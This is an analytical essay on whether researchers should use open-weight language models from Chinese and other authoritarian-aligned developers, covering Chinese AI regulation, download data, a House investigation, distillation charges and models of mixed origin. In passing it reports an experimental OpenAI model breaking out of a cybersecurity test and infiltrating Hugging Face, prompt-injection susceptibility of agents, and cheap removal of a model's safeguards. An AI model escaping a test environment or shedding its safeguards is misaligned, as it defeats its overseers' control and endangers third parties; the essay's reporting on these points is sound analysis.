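# Choosing language models for research when the developer answers to an authoritarian state

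## How research came to depend on open-weight models from China

A large language model is a computer program that responds to a question or instruction by generating text one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from what came before. These models are now common research tools. Computer scientists study how they work internally, and researchers in medicine, chemistry and many other fields adapt them to their own material. Training one from scratch costs more than most universities can afford, so research groups usually start with a model built by someone else, increasingly a company in China. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, the most downloaded family of freely available models.

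Alibaba and its Chinese competitors answer to a one-party state that regulates what language models may generate. People disagree about whether this should affect which models researchers choose. Some think researchers should avoid models from such developers. Others would judge each model by its measured behaviour, wherever its developer is based. A third group would choose by openness, meaning how much of the model and its training the developer has published. The same questions arise for developers funded by other authoritarian governments and, in a different form, for companies in the United States.

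### How developers make a language model

Training begins with *pretraining*. A developer collects a very large body of text, filters it and splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model starts as a network of random numbers. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. After trillions of these small corrections, the network can plausibly continue almost any text. The learned numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, with 7 billion being small and several hundred billion large.

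A pretrained model continues text, but it does not dependably answer questions. The developer therefore trains it further, first to imitate example responses written by people or another model. Then the model generates several responses to the same prompt, raters or an automatic scorer grade them, and more training makes responses like the highly graded ones more likely. Much of a model's tone and most of its tendency to decline certain requests come from this stage. Anyone who has the weights can later continue the process with a smaller set of examples. This is called *fine-tuning*, and it produces a *derivative model*.

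People make choices at every step that affect what the model says. Those who select and filter the training text limit what the model can learn. If they remove most accounts of an event, the model will know little about it. Those who write and grade the answers used in training determine how the model treats a disputed subject. A company that offers the finished model as a service can also add hidden instructions at the start of each conversation and run separate software that blocks listed words. A government can intervene at any of these points, so a researcher who wants to know how a model was shaped has to ask about each of them.

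### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A *closed model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anybody can download, usually without the training data. A *fully open model* comes with its weights, training data, code and training recipe, so others can inspect the training and in principle repeat it. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, are fully open. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University survey of Chinese models, notes that few others are. The four Chinese model families it profiles (Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5) are open-weight, and their developers released the weights, architecture and code.

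Downloading a model's weights gives a researcher much more privacy and control than using the developer's service. A prompt typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to computers that the company controls. It may travel to China, where, as Meinhardt and colleagues warn, the government could obtain it by legal or extralegal means. A prompt given to the same model on a university's own machine stays there. The developer cannot see the experiment, change the model halfway through or withdraw it. When a company retires a closed model, by contrast, nobody can replicate findings that depend on it, as Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) observe in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. A group without suitable hardware can get most of the same protection by paying a trusted host to run the weights.

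A downloaded model runs without the keyword blockers and hidden instructions used on the company's servers. But anything the developer trained into the weights, including refusals and slanted answers, remains until somebody trains it out.

### What makes a developer authoritarian-aligned

An *authoritarian-aligned developer* is one whose choices a non-democratic government can direct through law, ownership or funding. The term implies nothing about what the engineers believe. There are three things to check: whether the law obliges the developer to build the government's requirements into its models, whether the state owns or finances the developer, and whether the state sets the purposes of the developer's work, as it does for a government laboratory.

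Chinese developers come out differently on these tests. All those that offer models to the Chinese public carry the legal duty, but their funding differs. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Z.ai as a spin-off of Tsinghua University with state entities among its investors, while DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, and seems to have succeeded with little or no state support. Alibaba is publicly traded, and it and Tencent helped to fund Moonshot AI. As for purposes, the Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since its national AI plan of 2017, but mostly by creating favourable conditions, such as talent and computing infrastructure, and less by paying companies to release models.

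The definition also covers developers outside China. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, develops the Falcon models, and Miller and colleagues found 12 papers whose research required Falcon's weights. Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state, develops the GigaChat models. Both developers are clearer cases than DeepSeek when judged by ownership.

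Critics have good reasons to distrust the label "authoritarian-aligned". Every company obeys the law of its country, so a legal duty is informative only if one says what the law requires. Nationality is also a crude measure of control. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, the fullest count of open-model use, sort models by the headquarters of the releasing organisation and call this an imperfect proxy. Many models also draw on work from more than one country. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's American Llama models to imitate its own R1, and Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base of its flagship model. The Singaporean model's developer is not authoritarian-aligned, but part of the model's training took place at a company that is.

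According to press reports that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, however, some DeepSeek executives came under travel restrictions after the company became famous. If so, the state can have considerable power over a developer that takes no state money. For a researcher, the label is most useful as a reason to ask which of the three kinds of control applies, and how strongly.

### China's rules for generative AI

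The legal duty in China comes mainly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued them on 10 July 2023, as the Library of Congress's *China* (2023) records, and they took effect that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides an English text.

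Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of virtues, including patriotism and the rule of law, that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. It prohibits, among other things, incitement to overturn the socialist system, separatism, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

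Enforcement continues after filing. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 19 lets inspectors demand an account of the training data, its sources and its labelling rules. Penalties under Article 21 range from warnings and correction orders to suspension of the service and criminal prosecution.

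None of this tells an engineer what to do on a given morning. For that there is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, whose stated purpose is to support filing and testing. Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The English version, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its requirements follow the stages of training closely:

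- Before collecting text from a source, the developer samples it. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not use that source. All remaining data then goes through a filter.
- The people who label data for safety training work from rules that should cover 31 types of risk. The first eight types are violations of core socialist values. The rest include discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of copyright.
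- A bank of at least 2,000 test questions covers the same 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of them.
- Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, contain questions that the model must refuse and questions that it must not refuse.

The 90 percent requirement matters to anyone who downloads the weights because it applies to the model's own output before any other processing. A developer therefore cannot meet it merely by putting a keyword filter in front of an unaltered model. The questions that a model must answer include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question about China would fail. This pushes developers towards acceptable answers on these subjects, which are harder for a user to notice than refusals.

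It is less clear how strictly officials apply these rules. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that the more stringent provisions are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they replace their models. Article 2 of the Measures also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so on a plain reading a laboratory that only published weights for specialists abroad would have no obligations under them. The large developers are not in that position, since they also serve the home market. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that when a company builds a model for legal use in China, the content rules shape its work from data collection through to fine-tuning. How much the rules affect a model's answers has to be tested.

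### How much research uses these models

Chinese leadership in open models is recent. The French company Mistral dominated in November 2023, when Lambert and Brand's download series begins. Meta took over in 2024 with Llama 3, and many Chinese laboratories had started by building on Llama. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba followed with Qwen3 in April. Meta's Llama 4, released the same month, disappointed its users. By late July 2025, cumulative downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American ones.

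The gap has since widened. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026 they had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European models. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice Llama's 476 million. The share of new derivative models based on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026.

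Download counts, however, record only requests to the server that stores the file. An automated software test that fetches the same small model repeatedly therefore adds more to the total than a laboratory that fetches a model once and runs it for two years. Downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, do not count. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the total, so the figures describe small models best. The total is also uncertain, since Lambert and Brand give it as over 3 billion in one place and 2.04 billion in another. The regional figures add up to the smaller number.

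Other counts differ substantially. Hugging Face put the Chinese share of all downloads on its site at 41 percent in spring 2026 (龙, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 2026), while the share among the language models that Lambert and Brand track is about 56 percent. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Hugging Face report of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. That is three times what Lambert and Brand found for the family's whole history up to March. The counts must cover different sets of files. They all put Chinese models ahead, but I would not rely on any single total.

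Downloads also don't show who is doing research. To find out, Miller and colleagues searched for papers that named one of eight open-weight families in the title or abstract, then read the most cited to see whether the work needed the weights. They found 258 cases, from 242 papers, in which it did. Two thirds of these cases involved fine-tuning, and roughly a quarter involved examining the model's internals. In papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the replies. Universities contributed to 87 percent of the open-model papers.

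The study gives solid evidence that research depends on open weights, but little evidence that it depends on China. Only 17 of the 258 cases involved Qwen, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their selection over-represents American models. The papers date from 2019 to 2024 and the newest model family from April 2024, before the developments that put Chinese developers in the lead.

In WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* (2026), the journalist Will Knight gave a more recent count, based on the 5,290 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Qwen appeared in 63 papers with at least one author at an American institution, while Llama, an American model, appeared in 106 with at least one author at a Chinese institution. Dependence therefore ran in both directions. Knight used OpenAI's coding model Codex to search the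 papers, checked as many results as possible by hand, and warned that such models make "surprisingly stupid mistakes". His Qwen count also excludes papers without an author at an American institution. An earlier WIRED article, *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen*, put the number of NeurIPS papers using Qwen, from any country, in the hundreds.

### Why researchers choose them

Researchers choose Chinese open-weight models mainly for their quality. "A lot of scientists are using Qwen because it's the best open-weight model," the computer scientist Andy Konwinski told WIRED. Lambert agrees in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, ranking licences, model sizes and documentation as secondary reasons. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' comparisons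 of answers, though they note that developers can game such rankings. A year later, the leading open models trailed comparable closed ones by two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

Price matters too, especially for groups that rent access instead of running their own machines. The same summary lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. GLM-5.2 scored higher in a test of web-page design. Licences have also become looser. Alibaba restricted two of its Qwen 2.5 models to research use, but it released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights. DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. These licences let researchers publish a fine-tuned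 model alongside their paper.

Then there is size. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can run on one graphics processor or a small cluster, which is what a university laboratory tends to have. Qwen3 comes in eight sizes, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, so a student can try an idea on a laptop and repeat it on larger relatives of the same model. The most downloaded model in each size class, from Lambert and Brand's snapshot of 23 May 2026, shows where there are established alternatives:

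| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Developer | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba (China) | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Alibaba (China) | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta (US) | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Meta (US) | 21.6 million |
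| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 24.8 million |

American models lead in four of the seven size classes, though in two of those four the leader is a Llama model from 2024. Chinese models are hardest to avoid among the smallest and largest models. Between 1 and 5 billion parameters, where experiments are cheapest, seven of the ten most downloaded models are Qwen and the other three are Llama. A group avoiding Chinese models could find another model for most single experiments, but it would have more trouble replacing a family of closely related models in so many sizes.

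## The case for avoiding models from authoritarian-aligned developers

A research group that gives up Chinese models loses, above all, the widest choice of small ones. People who recommend doing so think this is a low price compared with what may follow from relying on them. Most of them write about national security and not about research methods. Two of the fullest statements of their view in 2026 came from the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives, and from Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Neither sets out a formal argument, but their reasons combine into one:

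1. The developer answers to a government that demands political control over what models generate, and it cannot refuse.
2. The choices the developer made in training persist in whatever other people build on the model.
3. Users cannot fully inspect those choices, so testing cannot rule out the harmful ones.
4. Wide use creates dependence that is costly to undo, and the cost becomes obvious only once the dependence exists.
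5. Origin alone is therefore a reason to look elsewhere, even if nobody has found a fault in the particular model.

Much of this case depends on the claim about inspection. If a laboratory could examine every model completely, it could judge each one without considering the developer's country. Where testing falls short, the user has to trust the developer, and a developer that cannot refuse its government is harder to trust. The claim about dependence is separate. If it is right, it counts even against a model known to be harmless, because the problem comes from how many people use it.

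### Legal control and the spread of models

China's content rules for generative AI are only part of the legal case. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, also cites two laws from 2017. The National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", and the Cybersecurity Law requires them to cooperate with the security services. Under rules from 2021, Chinese companies must also report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, so the intelligence services could learn of a flaw in a popular model before its users do. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse the Communist Party. Because this argument concerns what the government could demand, a developer's clean record does little to answer it. However, the argument doesn't show that the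 government has ever made such a demand about a particular model.

Remler describes two ways Chinese AI threatens the United States. One is direct use by the state for military planning, cyber operations, surveillance and censorship. The other is the spread of Chinese models abroad through open weights and low prices. Remler argues that this spread gives hostile states and criminals capable models with weak safeguards, puts Party-approved ideas and security flaws into foreign software, and makes foreign institutions dependent on Chinese suppliers, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

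A researcher's choice mainly affects how widely a model spreads. The Chinese army, for example, can use Qwen whether or not a laboratory in Toronto does.

Remler accepts that running the weights locally keeps data from going to China, but argues that other risks remain. A local copy of a DeepSeek model keeps its political slant and its weakness to prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, found that agents (models that can act, for instance by sending email or running code) were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions when built on DeepSeek models than on American ones. Remler also doubts that anyone can keep harmless and critical uses separate, since code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor.

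All this concerns models as their developers released them, but many researchers alter the weights first. Remler, one of the most thorough advocates of this position, is less certain that a developer's choices persist in what others build. He lists the persistence of political training after fine-tuning among the subjects that need sustained study. His main proposals are for the US government to test Chinese models faster and more often, and they depend on testing being able to reveal a good deal.

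### The House investigation

Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Committee on Homeland Security, published the joint report on 20 November 2026. They want the United States to build its own open-weight models and to keep Chinese ones out of federal work. The accompanying release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts dismissed the inquiry as politically driven. The chairmen were arguing for a policy, but neither that nor the criticism makes their evidence wrong.

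They questioned three American companies. In April they wrote to Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and in July to DoorDash, the food delivery service. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The chairmen also drew on classified briefings and on closed meetings with officials, industry representatives and academics.

Their report, which the House Committee on Homeland Security posted, has five findings. First, Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy, though much of their use is hard to track. Second, companies adopt them because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the best available, and the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and quality. Third, much of the apparent Chinese progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms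 help supply training data. Fourth, open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent, and the developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away. Fifth, the risks are rising as the models grow more capable, because their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

The companies' evidence is the most useful for judging how burdensome dependence is. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assists guests and hosts in about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could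 take up to six months. But DoorDash also told the committees that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately, so its evidence only weakly supports the claim that dependence is hard to undo.

Anysphere's case better supports the worry about inspection. The company built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models had no simple way to know they were using one.

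The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned against both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen's other example is DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Police forces, farmers and power companies had come to rely on its drones by the time the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives a reason to expect the same pattern again, which is that buyers look at the initial price and ignore security.

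The comparison works better for the cost of removal than for the danger of leaving something in place. A network operator needs updates and repairs from its supplier, which gives the supplier continuing access. Alibaba cannot access weights once they are downloaded, and they run without its support. The chairmen instead stress that models would be harder to remove later, because inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but anyone can download a model, rename it and put it into another product.

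### State money and military ties

The chairmen write that leading Chinese developers keep operating at heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They also cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Their claim is stronger than that of Meinhardt and colleagues, who wrote a year earlier that state help was mostly indirect. Both accounts can be true if support varies between companies, as it seems to. Remler reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, gets much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises, while DeepSeek is a research project of its parent hedge fund. A researcher who cares about funding would therefore have to look up the particular developer.

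The military claims also centre on Zhipu. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, which the committees believe handles signals intelligence and cyber espionage, visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) notes that the committees do not say what the visitors discussed.

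The same article describes military purchasing notices that name Chinese models. An October 2024 notice specified GLM for an office network, and a July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where it was to support "intelligent attack". The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The notices are better evidence about the army than about the developers, since an army can download open weights without permission. Military use is also not unique to China. Remler notes that American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models to help with targeting in Iran in 2026. The visits to Zhipu are stronger evidence of a tie, but they concern only one company, which the US Commerce Department had already put on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025.

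### The charge of wrongful distillation

A separate objection concerns how Chinese developers made their models. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

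The companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They collected the American models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers, and switched automatically to another route when blocked. This broke the American companies' terms of use. The agencies add that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

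OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). As direct competitors they have an interest in the charge, but they also have the records of who used their models. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander" when the White House made it in April. The agencies object to taking outputs without permission and hiding it, so the more measured defence that distillation is common would not answer them. They themselves call the technique legitimate and useful in research, and DeepSeek legitimately distilled its own R1 into smaller models.

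Even if every allegation is true, the allegations concern what six companies did, and would apply to any developer that did the same, whether Chinese or American. They also complicate the claim that a model's behaviour reflects its developer's choices, since a model trained on Claude's answers presumably inherits some of Anthropic's choices too. But in the remarks that Axios reported, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation can strip out the safeguards meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful.

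The dispute may affect researchers whichever models they use. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation. An honest researcher who collects thousands of answers from a closed American model could therefore trigger a false alarm and receive altered data without warning.

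### What applies to an experiment

The chairmen and Remler mostly have companies and governments in mind, and Remler concedes that "not all uses of Chinese AI are equally dangerous". Airbnb's assistant reads messages from strangers and handles customers' details, so an attacker could try to hijack it. Airbnb also needs the assistant to keep working, and a change of model could disrupt the business. A doctoral student who loads Qwen on an isolated university machine to study its internal workings faces neither risk. The chairmen also see danger in Zhipu's newest model, which an American developer reported can build complete cyber exploits on its own. The student cannot reduce that danger by avoiding Chinese models, because attackers can download Zhipu's model anyway, and removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400.

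A laboratory that lets a model act as an agent, with access to its files and passwords, runs the same risk of hijacking as a company with a live system. A laboratory that publishes a model derived from Qwen passes on whatever remains of the original training, perhaps to people who never learn where the model came from. In any experiment, including the student's, the developer's choices might affect the result.

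Dependence is less serious in research, since nobody can withdraw a model that a laboratory has already downloaded, but access to future models is less certain. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable, and the chairmen refer to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to them. A laboratory that had built its methods around Qwen would then keep the old versions but get no new ones. Switching to a closed American model would not solve this problem, because its developer can retire it at any time. One laboratory's downloads hardly change the total, so refusing Chinese models for the sake of national independence would be more about acting responsibly than about reducing risk.

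The text of Chinese law establishes the premise about government control for China's large developers, but the premise would need separate evidence for a developer in Abu Dhabi or Moscow. The premises about persistence and inspection need experiments that show how much political training survives when a researcher fine-tunes a model, and whether tests can find behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. A comparison with American and European models matters just as much. If their users also inherit choices that they cannot inspect, avoiding one country's models would replace one set of unknowns with another, and the case for avoidance would depend on how much the governments behind the models differ.

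## The case for judging the model and not its maker

The opposing view is that a researcher should judge a model by how well it does the task at hand and whether it has faults that would affect that task. A downloaded model is a file of numbers that stays the same until its holder changes it. The holder can test it with any question, as often as necessary, and other people can check the results with the same file. If the model behaves badly, fine-tuning may correct it. On this view, the developer's country is at most a hint about which faults to look for.

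An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the task matters. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model. Weak safeguards are a fault in a public chatbot, as critics of Chinese models say, but they made the model usable for this investigation. An American open-weight model might have worked too, but nobody could have identified the suitable models by their countries of origin.

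### When origin counts as evidence

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting something because of where it came from without considering its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists can test the structure by other means, so the daydream is no reason to believe or doubt it.

Some inferences from origin are sound, however. A shopper who avoids a dairy with a record of contamination reasons well, since shoppers can't test the milk. Origin is evidence when it predicts a defect, but once somebody has tested the product, it matters only if it predicts a defect the tests would miss. Anyone who wants to reject a model because of its origin therefore has to say what that defect might be.

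The US government judged a product by its origin in June 2024, when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, cites the ban as a precedent for restricting Chinese developers. Russian law obliged Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, and its software had privileged access to users' computers. The Commerce Department considered this an unacceptable risk however well the product performed. Using origin was reasonable in that case because antivirus software receives constant updates from its maker and can change the day after a test, which downloaded weights do not. The precedent therefore fits DeepSeek's online service much better than a copy of Qwen on a university's own machine.

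### Merton's universalism

People who want to keep nationality out of science often appeal to the American sociologist Robert Merton. In a 1942 essay, he described four norms of science, including *universalism*, which requires scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whatever the author's race, nationality, religion or class. Merton was writing while the Nazi government promoted a "German physics" that rejected relativity as Jewish. He pointed out that a decree from Nuremberg could not invalidate the Haber process, a German method of making ammonia, and that someone who hated the English could not repeal the law of gravitation.

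But Merton's norm, as he stated it, applies to claims, so it doesn't forbid researchers from considering a model's developer. A model's weights are neither true nor false, and most researchers use them as an instrument. The author's identity adds nothing to a mathematical proof because readers can check each step, but laboratories do ask who made an instrument because they can't see everything it does. A biologist choosing an antibody, for example, considers the supplier's record of quality control.

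The norm does limit how they may do so. A legal obligation to shape a model's political answers is an impersonal criterion, unlike being Chinese, because one can ask about it for any developer, including an American one. The norm also applies in full to results obtained with a model, since those are claims. A reviewer who would accept a finding based on Llama should accept the same finding based on Qwen, unless there is reason to think the choice of model changed the result.

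### Models with no single nationality

A rule based on nationality works only if each model has one. Two models that American companies released in 2026 do not fit easily.

The first is Composer 2, the coding model whose undisclosed Chinese base came up in the House investigation. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the team chose that base. The candidates included three Chinese models, which the team compared on answering factual questions about coding, reconstructing a file after many edits, and predicting the company's private code.

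| Candidate | Coding questions answered correctly | Average error in reconstructed files (lower is better) | Error in predicting private code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 came first on two of the three tests, but the team chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 for its strong overall performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. The stated criteria do not include the developers' country. This is a clear example of judging models by the task, but the judgement was narrow, because all three tests measured coding ability and none would have revealed a political slant or a security flaw.

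Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large dataset of mostly code and then on simulated programming sessions. A Cursor employee, quoted in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. Composer 2 therefore has Chinese starting weights, although its developer is based in the United States and did most of that training. Its successor, Composer 2.5, has the same base, but Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so a product's base model can change from one version to the next.

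Accounts differ on whether an independent developer or Moonshot's staff discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch announcement was "a miss". Moonshot did not object, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the company described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. The omission matters even to someone who cares only about how a model behaves, because users who know that Composer 2 is built on Kimi can test it for faults that others have already found in Kimi.

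Inkling is a harder case. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by former OpenAI executives, released this 975-billion-parameter open-weight model in July 2026. The company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, so it contains no Chinese weights. But its mixture-of-experts layers, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token, largely follow the design of DeepSeek-V3. The company also confirms that the first round of fine-tuning, which took a small fraction of the total computing, used synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Most of the later training was reinforcement learning, in which the model made over 30 million attempts at tasks and an algorithm strengthened whatever earned high scores.

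A researcher could easily miss the Chinese contribution. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the description published with the weights, lists public, third-party and synthetic data without naming Kimi. Inkling would be allowed under a rule against Chinese weights but excluded by one against any training on Chinese models' outputs. The second rule would be very hard to apply because it depends on what developers choose to disclose.

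Some of what Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, may have started in an American one, if Moonshot distilled American models to build it. US agencies accuse Moonshot, among others, of wrongfully distilling American models, and Michael Kratsios of the White House has said that it used Claude Fable 5 to build its newer model, Kimi K3. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a path from American models to Chinese ones and back, which companies take because they may lawfully train on Kimi's outputs but not on GPT's or Claude's.

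Nobody disputes that Kimi K2.5 is Chinese, since Moonshot trained it under Chinese law. But these cases show that a yes-or-no rule gives arbitrary results for models further down the chain, where ancestry is also a weaker guide to behaviour. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". One question is a small test, but it shows that a derivative model need not repeat its parent's answers.

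### Who makes the argument, and why

The best-known defender of using Chinese models is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He acknowledged his commercial interest, saying that "free AI should be great for chips." He argued that a downloaded model doesn't give Beijing a back door, because its users can alter it and run it in an isolated environment. He also said that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy.

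On 24 July 2026, Huang shared an industry letter supporting open-weight models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signers, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. By 3 August, the copy posted by Microsoft had more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation. The signers argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let many people look for flaws. They accept that developers cannot recall weights after release, but oppose a ban as the remedy.

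The letter supports this position less than its timing suggests. It appeared while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models, but it never mentions China. It calls on the United States to lead in open-weight AI, and the House chairmen also want American open-weight models, so someone could sign the letter and still refuse to use Qwen.

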